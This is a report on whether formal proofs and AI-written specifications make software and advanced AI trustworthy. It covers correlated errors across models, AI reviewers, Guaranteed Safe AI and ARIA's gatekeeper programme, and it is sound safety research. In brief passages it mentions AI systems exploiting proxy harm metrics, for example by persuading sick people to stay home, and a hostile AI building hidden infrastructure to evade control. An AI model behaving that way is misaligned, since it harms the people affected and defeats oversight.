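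In an essay, Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck: "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." For everything else, Galois recommends partial specifications that are immediately useful, such as tests.

A single test specifies one case. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example that Max([1, 3, 2]) must be 3. No one is likely to dispute this, and it remains valid however programmers rewrite the function. But tests that break whenever someone reorganises the code describe how the program is built rather than what people want it to do.

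A general property covers more cases and can be just as hard to dispute. Anthropic tried its property-testing agent on more than 100 popular Python packages. The agent found that numpy.random.wald sometimes returned negative numbers, even though the distribution it draws from contains only positive values. You can recognise that as a mistake without a complete specification of NumPy. However, the agent's proposed fix was wrong, and people traced the bug to a numerically unstable calculation.

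A team that proves such properties still has reason to test. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the code with its own tests. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but his account matches what happened with CompCert and zlib.

In an ordinary application, the best candidates for proof are small parts with a clear boundary, such as Amazon's Cedar, which only decides who may do what. A bank's whole app may be impossible to specify, but the function that moves money between two accounts can be specified. One possible rule is that a transfer leaves the total of all balances unchanged. This rule would catch a program that credits the receiver twice, but it would also accept one that ignores every transfer. A stricter rule requires the sender's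 balance to fall by the amount transferred and the receiver's to rise by it. That can't hold when the sender and receiver are the same account, so somebody has to ask the bank whether a customer may make such a transfer and what should happen if one tries.

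## Does AI drafting of specifications solve the trust problem or move it?

A bank could ask an AI system to write a transfer function, its specification and a proof that the function meets the specification. Suppose the request doesn't mention transfers from an account to itself, and the system writes both the specification and the code to allow them. The proof checker accepts the proof, and the bank then has a verified function that follows a rule nobody at the bank chose.

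The argument that AI drafting only moves the trust problem has four premises:

1. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nothing more.
2. Only the people concerned can settle what they want.
3. An AI system's draft is a translation of what they want, and no proof covers the translation.
4. An AI system that reviews the draft may share the drafter's mistake.

If all four are true, people who once had to trust the code now have to trust the translation.

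### How well the premises hold

A proof of correctness is, by definition, relative to a specification. ahelwer.ca's *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) jokes that software is correct only if a deity declares it so or someone has a list of things it should do and proves that it does them. This dependence on the list matters more for a requirement like "handles transfers properly", which takes a lot of interpretation, than for one like "never crashes", which takes little. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but thinks people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified".

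The claim that only the people concerned can settle what they want is true of the bank but less true of ML-KEM, where a published standard gives the rounding constant. Sometimes even the people concerned can't settle the matter in advance. Metz, reporting for *The New York Times* on companies that use AI to verify software, notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. If the bank has never thought about transfers from an account to itself, it will decide quickly when asked and may later regret the decision. A human drafter would face the same difficulty.

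Human drafters also make mistakes when they translate requirements into formal specifications. Cryspen's human-written specification of ML-KEM contained two mistranslations of the standard. If a specialist used to write the specification from a client's description, AI drafting replaces the specialist's unproved translation with the AI system's. Whether this helps depends on which of the two makes fewer mistakes. AI drafting adds a translation only when the people who knew the requirement used to write the formulas themselves.

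So the first three premises show that some trust always remains, but not how much. That depends largely on the fourth, which is about how often separate readers make the same mistake.

### A thousand requirements

Suppose a request contains 1,000 requirements, one for each function. The code reflects a misreading of 10% of them, and so does the specification. The two readings may be independent, so that misreading a requirement in the code doesn't make misreading it in the specification more likely. Or one reading may produce both, as when a model interprets the request and then writes the code and the specification to match.

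| | Independent readings | One reading for both |
|---|---|---|
| Code and specification both right | 810 | 900 |
| Only the code wrong | 90 | 0 |
| Only the specification wrong | 90 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 100 |
| Proofs that succeed | Up to 820 | Up to 1,000 |
| Wrong functions among them | Up to 10 (1.2%) | Up to 100 (10%) |

If the code and the specification are each wrong on 10% of 1,000 requirements, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 requirements. At most 10 wrong functions would then have a successful proof, because the code and the specification may be wrong in different ways. For example, if the user wants [1,2,2,3] to become [1,3], the code may return [1,2,3] while the specification requires [2], the list of duplicates, so the proof fails.

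Someone who counted only successful proofs would prefer the single reading, although it can leave ten times as many wrong functions.

The table's figures rest on the assumption that a wrong specification rejects correct code. But a specification that is too weak accepts correct code, so some of the 90 proofs in the third row would also succeed. Those functions are correct, but if someone later replaces them with faulty versions, their specifications may accept those too.

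The benefit of independent readings also depends on what happens after a proof fails. If an AI agent always edits the specification to fit the code, all 100 of the code's misreadings end up with a proof. If it always edits the code to fit the specification, the program takes on the specification's 100 misreadings. Choosing at random also leaves about 100. The number falls to 10 only if somebody goes back to the requirement in each of the 180 cases where the code and the specification disagree, which is still a lot of checks but far fewer than 1,000.

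Some tools are designed to base both the specification and the program on a single reading of the requirements. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the English description of a network format into a special-purpose language. Another tool then generates a program from that translation and guarantees that the two match. 3DGen has produced programs for 20 standard formats, and it uses generated tests to refine the translation. Those tests matter a great deal because the program will repeat any misreading in the translation, and no failed proof will expose it.

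### Do separate versions make separate mistakes?

Engineers had a practical reason to study shared failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This makes the system much more reliable only if the versions rarely fail together.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same English document, which explained how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those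 of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently.

In one pair of programs from different universities, the Virginia program failed on 323 inputs. The California program failed on 936, fewer than one in a thousand of the inputs tested, including all 323 that the Virginia program failed on. If the two programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would most likely have had no failures in common.

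About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. But a shared misunderstanding can cause few shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and this made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

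A formal specification and a program differ more than two Pascal programs do. A specification of sorting has no loop, so it can't contain the same loop error as the code. But someone who forgets the 180-degree case can leave it out of a formula as easily as out of a program. Knight and Leveson also caution that their result may not extend to other applications, and their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long.

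In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original document to five agent systems running a total of 23 models, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

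Many of the agents made the same mistake on a condition that tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1) fit inside a circle of radius 2 centred on (2,0), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 2.5. Several agents calculated this second circle, so if the given radius were 2.2, their programs would wrongly answer that the points don't fit.

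Writing the programs in different languages didn't prevent this. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs can outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. A majority vote among several drafts of a specification would probably remove mistakes that few drafts make and keep those that most drafts share.

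The researchers in the two experiments disagree about whether the document caused the errors. Knight and Leveson, who had revised it after an earlier experiment, thought that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity in it. Ron and colleagues name two conditions about angles as ambiguous, and in their introduction they attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the document. Their analysis doesn't support that, because they class the mistake about circles, by far the most common, as an error in the programs.

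Two language models may also choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

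These percentages may overstate the models' similarity. Some wrong answers in a multiple-choice test are more tempting than others, so even unrelated readers would agree more often than chance. A specification can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question has answers, but some requests also have one tempting misreading, such as keeping one copy of each number when the user wants to remove every number that appears more than once.

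*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. It also marked right answers as wrong when it could not produce them itself. An AI reviewer of specifications could likewise approve a misreading it shares with the drafter or change a correct formula.

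*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. That measure is less useful here because the models forecast the same events, and two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing from each other or from shared data.

None of these studies measured how often an AI system's code and its specification contain the same misreading. In the example with 1,000 requirements, the number of wrong functions that pass verification can be anywhere from 0 to 100. Using different models for the code and the specification should reduce that number, but there is little reason to expect it to fall as low as 10.

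### What AI drafting makes easier

A specification is usually shorter than the code and its proof together, so there is less to read. Lahiri says a single well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions. A class invariant is a rule that a data structure must obey whatever operations a program performs on it. For a bank, one might be that the balance of every account equals the sum of its recorded payments.

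But AI systems can also produce specifications too long for anyone to read. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how a team used AlphaProof Code to verify Signal's compiled cryptographic library. The team and its AI agents drafted specifications of the cryptography, which led to over 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics. The agents then wrote 5.3 million lines to check the compiled program and flagged 1% for people to review. If that means 1% of the 5.3 million lines, people had about 53,000 lines to review, six times the length of seL4's C code.

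Letting an agent choose what people review saves a great deal of work, but it adds the agent's choices to the trusted base. An agent that has misread a requirement may not detect any uncertainty, and so may not flag the relevant lines.

Reviewing a draft is also easier than writing one. In the studies of temporal logic, people made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. That helps only if the reviewer knows enough to find faults. A post on benjamincongdon.me points out that people who don't understand a proof system can't "poke holes" in a specification an AI system has written for it.

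AI systems can make the reviewer's job easier by supplying examples with each draft. For the transfer function, a system could show that the specification accepts a transfer of £50 from an account to itself and leaves the balance unchanged. The bank can judge whether this behaviour is correct without reading a formula. The example is trustworthy only if a solver or a proof checker confirms that the specification accepts it. Without that check, the example may repeat a model's error about what the formula means.

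AI systems also make it easier to write several drafts and compare them. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which engineers wrote two independent formal specifications and used mathematical methods to check them against each other, which exposed errors before anyone had written a program. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications in three different languages, so they were independent only in syntax. Someone who asks one model for the same specification in Lean, Dafny and TLA+ may have the same problem.

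When two drafts differ, a solver can often find an input on which they disagree. Suppose one draft allows transfers from an account to itself and another forbids them. The solver produces such a transfer, and the bank has to decide whether to allow it. The comparison doesn't reveal gaps that both drafts share, so it is most useful when the drafts come from different people or different models.

### Cheap proofs and false security

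Several people who work on verification or testing have said publicly what they expect from AI. None claims that a proof removes the need to decide what to prove, but they differ, mainly over how hard that decision is and what else can go wrong.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann is one of the more optimistic writers on this question. In *Prediction* (2025), he expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering, and accepts that the challenge will then move to the specification. He considers this progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand, which took about 20 person-years for the seL4 microkernel. He adds that AI systems could translate between formal and ordinary language, and calls the danger of losing something in translation "a manageable risk".

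AI drafting saves labour, but that doesn't show that the risk is manageable. Kleppmann hopes people will stop looking at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces. But a compiler starts from source code that a programmer wrote or at least could have read. If an AI system also writes the specification and nobody reads it, the last thing a person has read is the request in English.

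Lahiri sees checking specifications as the main bottleneck. He doesn't expect people to review complete specifications for most software, so he proposes directing their attention to where it is likely to matter most, starting with a few questions like TiCoder's. He thinks how well this works will determine whether AI makes software "more reliable or merely more abundant". He also lists what is still missing, including methods for specifying changes to existing software, which make up most programming work.

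In the table above, the reading that lets through the most errors also produces the most successful proofs. This could create the false sense of security that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn about.

Press coverage can have the same effect. Tom's Hardware infers that "Signal is safe" from AlphaProof Code's proof, but the proof is about one cryptographic library and its specification. It doesn't cover the rest of the app or the phone it runs on.

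Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson of Antithesis thinks a mathematical proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His alternative is to test the whole system in a simulation that deliberately introduces faults. In an Antithesis press release (2026), he argues that without rigorous validation, AI tools create a new bottleneck because people still have to do the laborious work of testing and reviewing the results.

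Tests of that kind can expose a false assumption about the environment that a proof would rely on. But Antithesis also uses property-based testing, which requires someone to choose the properties. For example, someone has to decide that a transfer must not change the total of all balances before a simulation can detect a transfer that does. Wilson's method therefore needs a specification too, although a partial one may be enough.

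Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out his position in a May 2026 essay, "A shallow dive into formal verification". According to Kumar's *AI + Formal Verification*, Buterin expects programmers to write highly optimized code and prove that it meets a simpler, high-level specification. This approach suits cryptography, where the fast version of a calculation can be very hard to read but the slow version can fit on a page.

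EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes Buterin's proposal to verify only a small core of a system and run the less important parts in a sandbox, which limits the damage they can do. People would then have to judge only the core's specification and the sandbox's rules. CoinTurk's *Buterin ileri düzey yapay zeka ile doğrulanmış yazılımın kripto güvenliğinde dönüştürücü rol* adds that proved systems can still fail if developers verify a wrong assumption or overlook a hardware flaw.

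### Who checks the checker?

An AI reviewer's approval of a specification is useful only if the reviewer is reliable. A second AI system could check the reviewer, but it would need checking too. A plain-English explanation of the specification doesn't solve this problem, because the explanation may also be wrong.

The usual reply is that checking can stop at a judgement people can make reliably. Suppose a customer of the bank receives £20 in the morning and £50 in the afternoon of the same day. An employee can say whether the statement should list the £20 first, and a computer can then check whether the specification requires that order. The employee doesn't have to understand the specification or trust the system that wrote it.

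This reply works only if the person can answer the question. Nearly anyone can tell that [0,0,0] is not a sorted version of [3,1,2]. But people make mistakes even with small examples, as some programmers did when TiCoder's researchers asked them for the smallest missing number in a list. For ML-KEM, nobody can tell by looking whether 1 should decompress to 208 or 312, but the standard's formula gives 208, so the person can check the answer against the standard and go no further.

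A program also has to connect the employee's answer to the specification. A solver can do this without further translation by evaluating the formula for the two payments. If a model instead summarizes the formula in English for the employee to approve, the employee has approved only the summary, which may misstate the formula.

Someone must also ask the right questions, which is harder to arrange. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs in a million. If a specification were wrong on the same share of inputs, 200 random examples would have only an 8% chance of including a wrong one, and a person would have to judge all 200. A solver that compares two drafts of the specification can find such an input directly, but only if the drafts treat it differently.

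A person can sometimes judge a general statement instead of an example, which covers far fewer cases. Most people at a bank would agree that a transfer between two customers must not change a third customer's balance. If someone translates that sentence correctly into a formula, a proof checker can confirm that the specification implies it for every possible transfer. The translation could still be wrong, but the formula is short enough for a second person to check without reading the full specification.

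The reply therefore works best for small functions with few kinds of input, for calculations with a published standard, and for properties that people can state in a sentence. It works less well when no single example is decisive, as with the requirement that a server eventually answer, or when the property depends on what an attacker can do. Few users of a messaging app could say whether an attacker who steals a phone's keys should be able to read tomorrow's messages, and an expert who could may not think of every other question to ask.

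People who agree completely on a requirement may still be unable to judge a proof's assumptions about the environment. Everyone agrees that an image library shouldn't crash, but RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs by Anthropic and Theorem apply only to RISC-V programs that do one thing at a time and run in a model of Linux. Specialists have to examine that model and test it against actual machines to find out whether it matches the real Linux.

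## Can safety requirements on advanced AI systems be specified well enough to prove?

The proofs about image libraries rely on a model of Linux. A proof that an AI system gives safe medical advice, or runs a power grid safely, would need a model of patients or power stations, and a formal statement of what must not happen to them.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of highly capable AI systems should have to supply guarantees of this kind, because testing can't rule out failures that nobody happened to trigger. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Their proposal has three parts:

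- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the safety specification if the world model is right.

In the formula K, S ⊢ R, the world model belongs to K, and the safety specification is a formal version of R. Such a specification is more ambitious than one for sorting, which mentions only a program's input and output. A rule that a chatbot never recommends more than a certain dose of a painkiller concerns its output, but a rule that nobody comes to harm by following its advice concerns what happens afterwards, which may depend on facts about the user, such as how well their liver works.

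The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier can check each proposed action instead of the whole AI system, so nobody has to understand how the system works inside.

### Where a safety specification could come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to obtain a safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of this table is this report's addition and lists what people would still have to trust.

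| Level | Source of the specification | What people would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none | The AI system |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition and preference | The judges, and their choice of cases |
| 2 | People write it in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it | The interpretation |
| 3 | People write formal specifications of a few properties that are fairly easy to express | That the list contains everything important |
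| 4 | The top level is formal logic, but neural networks decide what some of its terms refer to | The neural networks |
| 5 | AI systems write it in parts, and people audit every part | The auditors, and the way the parts combine |
| 6 | People write formal specifications of comprehensive properties, with great effort | The authors |
| 7 | It encodes everything people might want, in every context | That it really does |

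The ranking compares the levels as if each had been achieved, so it doesn't help much in choosing which one to attempt. Level 7 ranks first, although nobody knows how to write a Level 7 specification. Level 3 is routine in some fields, where engineers already prove, for example, that a drone's controller keeps it within a safe region.

Level 5 is closest to how AI systems now draft software specifications. Auditing each part separately would not be enough, because two sensible parts can contradict each other, as with the two limits on a list's length that together made a precondition impossible to meet.

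"Harm" is especially hard to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on so many facts that the world model would have to be extremely detailed. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. Either way, people disagree about borderline cases, such as an honest prognosis that leaves a patient in despair.

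A common solution is to replace "harm" with something measurable, such as the number of hospital admissions. This number may track harm in ordinary circumstances but stop tracking it once an AI system searches for plans that keep the number low, such as persuading sick people to stay at home. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and it is the same problem as a search that exploits a weak specification. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing a number down. This reduces the incentive to exploit a flawed specification but doesn't correct the flaw.

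Learning the specification from people's behaviour has a different weakness. Most kinds of data fit several sets of preferences, and even an unlimited amount would not show which is right. A conservative rule, which forbids more than necessary, avoids some of these difficulties. One proposed rule is that an AI system should have no incentive to influence anything outside itself. That may be a good rule for a system that answers mathematical questions, but it is too strict for one that runs a power grid.

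### A safe distance between cars

Safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision, even though nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines safe driving in a formal model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three researchers, who work at the driving-technology company Mobileye, wanted proofs because testing takes too long. To show by driving alone that a self-driving car causes less than one death per billion hours, a company would need to drive about thirty billion miles, and it would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

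No car can avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them all from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore required only that the car never causes an accident, which meant they had to define blame. They first held the rear car responsible whenever it hits the car in front, but rejected this rule because the car in front may have rolled backwards down a hill. As with Meyer's file-sharing system, writing the rule formally exposed a case that the informal version had left out.

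For two cars driving in the same direction in one lane, the minimum safe distance is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, d is 0. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards.
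- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), ρ is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². If the rear car is sure to brake at 4 m/s², then

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.125 − 56.25 = 79.125 m

If it is sure to brake at 6 m/s², the third term falls to about 80.1, and d is only about 39 m.

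Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the rear car never hits the front one if the rear car responds properly whenever the distance between them becomes too short. A proper response is to accelerate by no more than a for the time ρ and then brake by at least b. The proof assumes that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying the model, has safety theorems for this situation and for cars that drive towards each other in one lane.

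No proof can settle whether the distance should be 79 m or 39 m, because someone has to decide how much traffic to give up for a margin that drivers will rarely need. If a car keeps 39 m because its maker chose a braking rate of 6 m/s², but it manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road, then in the worst case it hits the stopped car in front at about 18 m/s (65 km/h). But if every car keeps 79 m, a lane of cars 4.5 m long carries about 1,300 cars an hour, compared with almost 2,500 at 39 m.

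The choice of B is similar. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, even a car following 79 m behind can hit it at about 9 m/s. Only an infinite B is never too low, because it assumes the front car can stop instantly. The required distance would then be 135 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

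The proof also takes the cars' positions and speeds as given, so the sensors have to measure them correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues plan to use separate sensing systems whose failures are independent. If each of two such systems fails in one hour out of 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers can measure a rate of one in 32,000 far more easily than one in a billion. But heavy snow could blind a camera and a laser scanner at once, and then multiplying the two rates gives a figure that is far too low. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs also failed together.

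### What a proof about the physical world is worth

Following distance is a favourable case because the relevant physics can be written in one line. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the threats people fear most from AI are far from this simple. His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about the world is only as good as the model connecting those symbols to the world.

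Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. According to one analysis he cites, programming failures account for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

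His biological example concerns machines that make DNA to order. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need accurate starting data about a particular body. Misinformation also lacks a definition, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

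A reader of Dickson's post replied that he had attacked a much larger claim than his opponents make. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anyone's body. This is a good reply, because a program can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, and a prover can show that the comparison is correct. But this specification allows a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. A conservative version would allow only sequences from an approved list, which would block harmless new ones that researchers need. A program can be proved to meet either specification, but biologists have to decide which mistakes are worse.

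Dickson also treats the proposal as a promise of certainty, although Dalrymple and colleagues accept a bound on the probability of harm. They suggest including uncertainty in the world model. For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, the model could allow a range of actions, and the system would have to be safe under every one. The following-distance formula does this by covering any braking by the front car up to B.

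The world model may be wrong about more than people's behaviour. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Over an hour of driving, divided into 3,600 one-second steps, an ε of one in 10,000 gives a guarantee of only about 70%. To reach 99.9%, ε would have to be about one in 3.6 million. Someone has to estimate ε, most naturally by comparing the model's predictions with what happens in the world. That is a form of testing, so it works only if future conditions resemble past ones. For rare events it also needs a great deal of data, which is the problem that led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to look for proofs.

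Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is useful because other people can then dispute the assumptions. They argue less convincingly that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. A proof of safety has to cover every way an attack could succeed, while an attacker has to predict only one.

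### Starting with tasks that are easy to specify

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In their plan, powerful computers would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed specifications. Drones, laboratories and chip factories would also check proofs before acting.

They base the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it. The argument holds for a machine that the axioms describe completely. If the axioms describe the world only roughly, the lack of a proof may just mean that they omit the fact that makes the system safe.

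Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want AI systems to help write the specification but want that step to stay "in the hands of humans". In 2023 they considered writing the code and proving it correct the hard steps. AI systems have since become much better at both, so writing the specification now accounts for more of the difficulty.

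They would postpone requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with computer security, privacy and infrastructure. One of their examples of an easy specification is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Even this takes some care, because a thief with a stolen password satisfies the rule, and so does a computer that never lets anyone in. If "access" means only logging in, the rule doesn't cover someone who works out a secret key from the chip's power consumption. Still, security specialists know these cases well and can write them down, which nobody can yet do for the ways humanity might end.

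In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, another reader asked how anyone could specify that a program does no damage elsewhere, since a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on another continent. Omohundro's approach is to secure the database against anything the program sends. This replaces a specification about the whole world with one about a single product, but it doesn't protect people from bad advice, and it works only for verified systems. When a third reader suggested that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, Omohundro agreed that the problem was "potentially huge".

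### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is at ARIA, a research funding agency of the British government, where Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme. Its original plan, in 2024, was to show that AI could control power grids, supply chains and similar systems under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

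The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the work because he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire the necessary skills soon. Its £18 million went to software tools instead. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the total budget at £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The programme ends in late 2027.

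ARIA cites the speed of AI progress as a reason for giving up the physical applications. Its original hope that the most dangerous models would not be openly available had also turned out to be false. The difficulty of writing the specifications was not the reason. Earlier projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to learn what they needed. But the main effort has moved to the field where specifications are easiest to write, so the programme may end without showing whether the harder ones can be written.

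In the current *Safeguarded AI* plan (May 2026), Ammann writes that as AI systems produce more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that help people express what they want when their knowledge is partial or spread among several groups, and that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. A separate strand of research is about who should decide which risks are acceptable.

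### From checkable tasks to harder decisions

ARIA, like Tegmark and Omohundro, hopes that work on easily specified tasks will produce tools for harder ones. Many of the tools should carry over. A proof checker applies the same rules whether a theorem is about a firewall or a power grid. Verified software can confine an AI system to one computer whatever its task. A monitor can compare a world model with events as they happen and warn when they differ. If cars often brake at 10 m/s², for example, engineers would learn that B is too low, though perhaps only after an accident.

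Skill at formalising mathematics may carry over less well to safety requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI systems to translate the literature of mathematics and computer science into a formal language. If a prover can prove a translated statement, and the statement is as useful in later proofs as the original, the system treats the translation as correct and learns from it. The first test alone would favour weak translations, which are easier to prove. In mathematics, the second test is a good safeguard against this because a weakened theorem will often fail to support the results that depend on it. A definition of "harm" has no such later results, so it could be wrong without causing any proof to fail.

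An AI system's good record on tasks that people can check is therefore limited evidence about its work on tasks they can't. If it writes a faulty specification of a firewall, a break-in may reveal the mistake, but a trial based on its faulty specification of acceptable clinical risk may go ahead with the mistake unnoticed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

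Tools that find cases on which two drafts of a specification disagree should carry over too. For following distance, such a tool could show a gap of 50 m at 30 m/s, which is safe if b is 6 but unsafe if b is 4. It could also show the speed of the worst collision and the effect on traffic. Regulators would still have to choose, but they would know exactly what they were choosing between, which is better than arguing about the word "safe".

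Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing, but someone has to choose what "doing nothing" means. For a power grid, it could mean leaving every setting as it is, which might soon cause a blackout, or handing control back to human operators. An AI controller that caused ten blackouts a year could easily meet the limit under the first definition and exceed it under the second. Ammann hopes that specifications will end up "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Households, hospitals and factories might each prefer a different limit on blackouts, and a proof that the controller stays within the agreed limit would be equally valid whichever one they chose.
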